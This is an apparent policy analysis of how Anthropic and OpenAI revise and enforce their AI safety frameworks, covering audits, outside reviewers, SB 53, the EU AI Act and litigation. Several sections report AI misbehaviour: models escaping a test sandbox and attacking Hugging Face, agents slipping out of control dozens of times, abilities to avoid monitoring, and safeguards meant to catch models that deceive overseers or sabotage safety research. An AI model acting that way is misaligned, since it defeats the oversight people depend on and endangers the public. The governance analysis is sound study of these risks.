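| 31 March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Released Opus 4 under ASL-3 52 days later |
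| 14 May 2025 | Reduced the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop | Released Opus 4 eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Removed its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Had published its Opus 4.6 determination two weeks earlier |
| 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel weapons | Judged Mythos 5 to be below it two weeks later |
| 8 July 2026 | Revised the AI research threshold | Released Opus 5 later that month |

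Before 14 May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Version 2.2 also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone with lasting access to systems that process a model's weights, or the ability to request temporary access. Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if people bypassed the model's restrictions than if someone stole it. For automated research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which would not require stealing the weights.

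Critics replied that outsiders didn't know how many employees the exclusion covered. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is weak against insiders may also be weak against the outsiders it promises to stop. Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for amateur weapons makers but weaker for thieves who might use a stolen model to automate and speed up their own AI research.

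The critics also suspected that Anthropic's new controls met only the weaker standard. If the company had already concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, it might have briefly broken its own policy before the change, or it might have complied by using temporary measures. Anthropic appears not to have published the dates and security assessments that would settle this.

The novel-weapons revision raised the level of help a model must be able to provide to cross the threshold, but lowered how destructive the weapons must be. Under Anthropic's February 2026 wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team of experts make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since May, a model has had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19.

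Anthropic said the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that the company described the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. This understates the change, because a model could cross the threshold under one wording but not the other. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds close to the level of help in the old threshold, but it does not show that the revision changed the verdict, because the old threshold also required weapons far worse than COVID-19.

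### The promise to define ASL-4

The clearest dispute is over Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The definition was to include both the capability thresholds and the "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model was getting close. Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025, and Lovely reported that the company had not met the original commitment.

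A spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. According to Anthropic's changelog, the promise ended in March 2025. The company wrote there that thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels, so it made more sense to reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic was less open about removing the promise than about most of its changes. The policy document's changelog mentions the removal, but the March 2025 entry on Anthropic's public updates page describes the new commitment to reconsider thresholds without mentioning the promise it replaced.

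Anthropic staff replied that critics were wrong to say ASL-4 had disappeared, since the policy contained the CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 thresholds and the company had tested Opus 4 against both. Those facts are correct, but they only partly answer the complaint. AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, despite its number, and Anthropic had not specified the safeguards for CBRN-4. It also published its tests together with the results, although it had originally promised to define the warning signs before training an ASL-3 model. A developer that chooses its tests after seeing a model can more easily choose ones the model will do well on.

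When Lovely asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could change it without public scrutiny, the company's spokesperson denied that it could change the policy at any time and pointed to the required board approval. Requiring approval makes a careless change less likely, but it does little to prevent a change that the people involved share an interest in making, except to the extent that the trust or independent directors resist.

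The timing of a policy change is weak evidence of its motive. Suppose a company releases a major model every 60 days and revises its policy at random times. Each revision would have a 23% chance of falling within the two weeks before a release. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, so under these hypothetical assumptions, there would be about an 88% chance that at least one revision fell in that window. The timing of revisions probably isn't random, either, because staff preparing a launch read the rules closely and find problems in them.

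It is more informative to ask whether the model would have passed under the old rule. By this test, the ASL-4 change clearly mattered, because without it Anthropic would have had to define the warning signs earlier or break its promise. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the security and weapons changes mattered in the same way. Another revision may come soon, as UA.News reports that Anthropic is considering an update meant to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

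### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The most important promise Anthropic removed was its pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic still described this as a public commitment in version 2.2. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

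If competitors would cause most of the same harm anyway, a pause might prevent only a quarter of L. With C at 1 and L at 20, a developer that cared about everyone equally would have a cutoff of 20%. A selfish developer that bore a quarter of the loss would have the same cutoff if its safeguards worked perfectly. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a decision to continue whether the developer was worried about its competitors' behaviour or its own revenue.

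Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make this argument and it has not yet matched their protections. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether these conditions apply. It can still pause in other cases, and GovAI notes that it commits to keeping at least ASL-3 protections for the weapons thresholds whatever its competitors do.

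Calvin counts the end of Anthropic's unilateral pledge among his main criticisms. An AI safety researcher at a leading company told Lovely in February 2024 that voluntary commitments work only until companies get close to human-level AI, when competition takes over. The change fits that prediction, although Anthropic was open about its reasons.

OpenAI had already published a clause in April 2025 that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

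The conditions prevent OpenAI from matching the weakest competitor, but they can still allow a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a competitor's stop 40%. OpenAI could let its rate fall to 50% and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk might not prevent this, because once a dangerous model is widely available, a second one adds proportionately less risk. That limit is therefore easiest to meet in the situation that activates the clause.

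OpenAI would judge whether the extra risk was meaningful, and the framework doesn't require the board to approve the change. Anthropic at least requires its board and trust to approve a decision when a similar argument plays a major role in it. The public acknowledgement is a useful check. There appears to be no record of OpenAI having used the clause by November 2026, but competitors can affect a release even when the clause isn't used. The Safety Advisory Group already considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses safeguards, and OpenAI doesn't have to announce how much weight the group gave that risk.

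## Checks by staff, outside reviewers and the law

The staff who run a company's tests can see whether a report leaves out an alarming result, which people outside the company usually can't. If staff object to an omission and their managers disagree, they need someone else to report it to.

### Reporting a suspected breach

Anthropic has a reporting channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, analysed an early version, which let staff report anonymously through an outside service called NAVEX. Research partners and evaluation organisations seemed to be able to use the channel too. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also shared responsibility for the determinations that a report might question. Other misconduct fell under separate policies that Anthropic had not yet published.

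On 24 March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy, which it had released internally in February. The revision added more channels and let employees ask informally about a possible breach.

The informal route is useful because it is often hard to tell a breach from a poor decision. Testers who skip a required step have broken the policy. But if the chief executive and the officer read a complete report and conclude that a model is below a threshold, an employee who disagrees has probably not found a breach. The channel is therefore better suited to reporting skipped tests than to disputing how the results were judged.

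Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to investigate and to correct any violation it confirms. Until May 2024, the company's exit agreements gave staff good reason to keep quiet, because they threatened departing employees with the loss of vested equity if they criticised it. OpenAI dropped those terms after they became public.

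California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that took effect in January 2026, gives some of these employees legal protection. A developer may not retaliate against staff working on the most serious risks who report a substantial danger or a violation of the law to the authorities or to a manager with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. This could matter at OpenAI, whose framework does not entitle directors to see capability findings automatically. An engineer on an unrelated team who came across a suppressed result might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

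There appears to be no public case at either company of a staff report changing a determination. This is hard to interpret, because a report that managers resolved privately would leave no public trace. Anthropic's four lapses in 2024 became public through the company's own review. The internal Capability Report had already disclosed one of them, the missing elicitation techniques, so the decision-makers had that information whether or not anyone complained.

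### An audit team that reports to the board

A reporting channel depends on somebody noticing a problem and being willing to raise it, whereas internal auditors look for problems as their job. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposed that AI developers set up an internal audit team that reports to the board.

Schuett draws on the Three Lines Model, which internal auditors' main association uses to divide responsibility for risk inside a company. The first line is the people who build and run the product, and the second is the specialists who advise and challenge them on risk. The third line is internal audit, which tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. At OpenAI, the research teams are roughly the first line and the Safety Advisory Group is the second. The group can't easily be the third line too, because it would have to audit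 its own decisions.

Schuett argues for auditors because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably and go undetected, models can spread quickly once they are available, and developers do not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. An audit team could find procedures that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

To check a capability determination, auditors would need to see the test logs, drafts of the report and the record of who decided what. Suppose a team ran a biology test five times and reported only the lowest score. The directors would see a normal report, but an auditor could compare it with the logs. The auditor would have no authority to declare that the model had crossed the threshold, but directors who learned of the missing runs could reopen the question, and OpenAI's board can reverse the decision.

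Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefit depends on whether the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. The last limit is a serious problem in this field, because an auditor can confirm that testers followed their plan without knowing that a better prompt would have doubled the score. Capture is easier to prevent, for example by letting the board rather than the chief executive appoint the head of audit and set the budget.

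*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines practical choices, including how much technical information auditors should see, whether they should come from inside or outside the company, and how often they should audit, since frequent audits cause friction and rare ones go out of date. Auditors who examine more determinations are also more likely to come across a breach of procedure. If a company makes 50 determinations in a year and breaks its procedure in two of them, an auditor who picks 10 at random has about a 36% chance of including at least one of the two. Picking 25 raises the chance to about 76%.

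Neither company's safety framework describes a team of this kind. Anthropic's closest example is probably its Alignment Stress Testing team, which criticised the report on Claude Opus 4 before the decision. That team challenged the evidence, but auditors would also examine how the executives handled the challenge.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's reports

Outside reviewers don't depend on the company for promotion, but they usually need its permission to see anything. Under its current policy, Anthropic gives the reviewers of a Risk Report an unredacted or minimally redacted copy and expects them to criticise its reasoning and decisions in public. When it introduced this review process in February 2026, its models did not yet require such a review, but it was already running pilots.

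In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, in which the company argued that the danger from Claude Opus 4 pursuing its own goals was very low. METR and Anthropic's stress-testing team both agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the report's arguments and evidence.

METR raised more basic objections in later reviews. It questioned Anthropic's reliance on staff surveys, and in October 2026 it concluded that the August Risk Report had understated how much AI research at the company was speeding up.

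Better access probably explains part of this change. A reviewer who reads only a finished report can find gaps in the argument but will have trouble noticing evidence the company left out. For the October assessment, METR saw internal data and interviewed staff, so it could compare the August report with what was happening inside the company. The subject had also become more contentious because Anthropic's models were closer to the threshold than in 2025.

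About a month after METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. METR may have influenced that statement, but it couldn't make the company change its earlier finding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now require a review, but the reviewers' conclusions don't bind the company either.

Developers also decide what to do about the findings of reviewers who test their models directly. They did so when Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Opus 4, and when the UK AI Security Institute reported abilities that could help GPT-6 Astra avoid monitoring. The AGI panel that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in 2025 would have had more power, because it could have rejected OpenAI's declaration of AGI.

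Outside reviewers with binding authority might delay a needed fix or block a safe release by mistake, because they see less of a model than its developers do. They would also need protection from pressure, since a company would have more reason to choose lenient reviewers if their verdict were final. Having a public body appoint them would reduce that danger, but the body would need enough expertise to choose well.

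### Compliance reviews and embedded evaluators

In another kind of outside review, the reviewer checks only whether a company followed its own framework. A reviewer of the Astra decision, for example, could have checked when OpenAI finished specifying its safeguards, what work continued before then, and whether the Safety Advisory Group saw a complete Capabilities Report. The reviewer could have answered most of these questions from dated internal records, and would not have needed to judge whether the model could attack "many" hardened systems.

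Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic planned to commission an outside review about once a year to check whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. The review would not assess whether the resulting decisions were right. Such a review can catch a skipped test or a missing signature, but a company with a vague framework could pass while making poor decisions. For example, if the policy sets no deadline for informing the board, a reviewer can't fault the company for informing it late.

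In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a determination over weeks, seeing the tests that produced alarming results and the discussions about what those results meant. Testers working from outside a company often get a nearly finished model and a short deadline, as the UK institute did with Astra.

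METR worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, but the company redacted much of the key evidence. Embedded evaluators would see even more confidential material, so a company could show them almost everything and still leave the public unable to check their conclusions. The rules on what evaluators can publish will therefore matter about as much as their access.

As far as is publicly known, the promise covered access but gave the evaluators no veto. An evaluator who thought a determination was wrong would have to persuade the executives, tell the board or speak publicly. Speaking publicly is useful only if the evaluators can publish a disagreement without the company's approval and their organisation could survive losing access afterwards.

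### What the laws require

Several laws now cover the frameworks that developers used to write voluntarily. In each of them, the developer still makes the first determination.

| Law | Thresholds | Internal governance | Truthful reporting | Public power over the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer publishes how it sets and assesses its own | It describes how it makes sure that staff follow the framework | It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or its compliance | The attorney general can sue for penalties but can't issue a new determination |
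| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The developer defines risk tiers and decides what risk is acceptable | It assigns responsibility for oversight and independent assurance | It sends the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model | The European Commission can evaluate a model and order its restriction or withdrawal |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer publishes its own, much as in California | It describes its governance, much as in California | It may not make false statements and must report serious incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general can sue for penalties |

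SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a framework and makes it legally enforceable. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI sets a much higher threshold for severe harm. A company may therefore have legal duties concerning a danger that would not move a model to the High or Critical level.

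SB 53 does not set the thresholds. A developer can revise its framework, and could even narrow a threshold shortly before assessing a model, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law also requires developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any.

Some companies keep their legal duties separate from their safety policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses SB 53's requirements in separate documents. Breaching the policy might therefore not break the law, even if both cover the same model. Readers who want to know what a regulator can enforce have to compare the two texts.

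The EU comes closest to letting a public body replace the developer's judgement. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories are expected to define tiers of risk, usually by what a model can do, and to use independent evaluators in many cases. The internal audit proposal is also relevant, because the code calls for somebody to assure the board that the company's risk management works.

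Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a risk. In a serious case, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It wouldn't need to decide whether the model was High or Critical under OpenAI's definitions, because the legal question is whether the model poses a systemic risk. So far, there appears to be no public case of the Commission using this power against a leading developer's determination.

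Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An audit can show whether a company did what it promised, but the industry changes a lot in a year. Between July and early November 2026, Anthropic published determinations on Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, as well as smaller models. An annual auditor might not examine any of them until the company had already replaced the first.

None of the American laws sets up the kind of system Anthropic recommends for the industry, in which third parties would decide whether a developer's safety arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review these arguments under voluntary arrangements in the meantime. It also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence so that developers don't gain by moving to the country with the least demanding standards.

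### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first prominent test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. If the accusation was right, OpenAI had probably also broken SB 53.

OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. Under its framework, that rating calls for protections in case a model used widely within the company is misaligned. These protections are meant to catch a model that deceives its overseers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before deployment.

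OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It gave this interpretation in the safety report released with the model, and said the model had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI based this finding on substitute tests and expert judgement, including that of the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

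The two readings lead to different outcomes for the same model:

| Reading of the rule | Cybersecurity finding | Autonomy finding | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | High | Not needed | Required |
| OpenAI | High | Not demonstrated | Not required |

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted the autonomy finding, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks without help. It argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

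Even if OpenAI's reading were correct, its position would have a further weakness, because the company treated uncertainty inconsistently. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* confirms that the High rating was a precaution, but the company withheld the safeguards because it had no demonstration of long-range autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed to show that the model lacked it, which OpenAI admitted it couldn't measure definitively.

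That does not prove a violation. A court might find the wording unclear enough to accept OpenAI's interpretation. SB 53 also exempts misleading statements that were made in good faith and reasonable at the time, which could protect the company's claim of compliance. The exception would help OpenAI less if the alleged violation were a failure to follow the framework.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project could publish its complaint but not take it to court under that law. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By November 2026, there appeared to be no public finding or fine over GPT-5.3-Codex. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the episode was embarrassing because the law requires only that companies choose their own plan, follow it and tell the truth about it.

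The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that the models appeared to have worked independently for days. Johnston said they clearly had the autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex supposedly lacked, and asked where the safeguards were. The incident involved newer and stronger models, so it doesn't establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do, but it makes OpenAI's decision to rely on a lack of autonomy look riskier.

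Calvin and Johnston also thought the models in the attack had reached Critical. Johnston saw a possible defence in the wording, because the threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the attack had involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the threshold. It said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review that the company was conducting with outside advisers. Outsiders could compare the definition with a public incident, but they could not obtain a formal determination.

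### When an incident leads to court

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the law covers only incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Reports go to the state and not necessarily to the public.

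This gap also affects capability findings. An escape from a test environment is some of the best evidence of what a model can do, because nobody has to guess how a test score would carry over to a real target. If a company is allowed to keep an escape private, outsiders can't ask whether the company considered it when determining the model's capabilities. In this case, Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, and OpenAI then came forward voluntarily.

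California eventually used other laws. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, announced an investigation in September and soon demanded documents from OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He already had a separate agreement with OpenAI about the powers of its safety committee.

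California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape, and of failing to follow its own internal policies. The suit relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of an escape in the weeks before the attack.

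The lawsuit suggests that a public authority can still struggle to get information from a developer. Bonta's office claims that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation that the company obstructed the investigation. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports the office's view that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg". No court has ruled on these allegations.

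In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that California's suit singled out one company for a problem every major laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. A court could do that without deciding whether any model was High or Critical. Past determinations might still become evidence, since a High rating in cybersecurity would help the state argue that OpenAI knew a model was dangerous. This could encourage companies to strengthen their safeguards after a positive finding, or make them more reluctant to record one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements counters that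 reluctance, but only if somebody can prove that the company knew its statement was misleading.

Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also describes an inquiry by attorneys general from 15 states and an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Such an order would make an outside check a condition of development, which no American law in the table does.

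### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred voluntary rules. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the accord, a self-described statement of principles, commits the companies to "robust internal controls". It also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company. In 2025, Trump had signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety.

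The committee would change little at OpenAI, whose Safety and Security Committee can already halt a release. An external auditor could add more, especially if it saw the records behind a determination and reported directly to the board. The accord does not give the auditor legal power to overturn a finding, and each company would presumably still supply the thresholds for the auditor to check.

On 2 October, when companies were only beginning to adopt the accord, Duball described it as a self-regulatory framework in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. No law penalises a signatory simply for failing to appoint an auditor. A company that claimed to have an independent auditor and then withheld the records might face greater legal risk, because California, in its case against OpenAI, already treats unkept public assurances about safety as deception.
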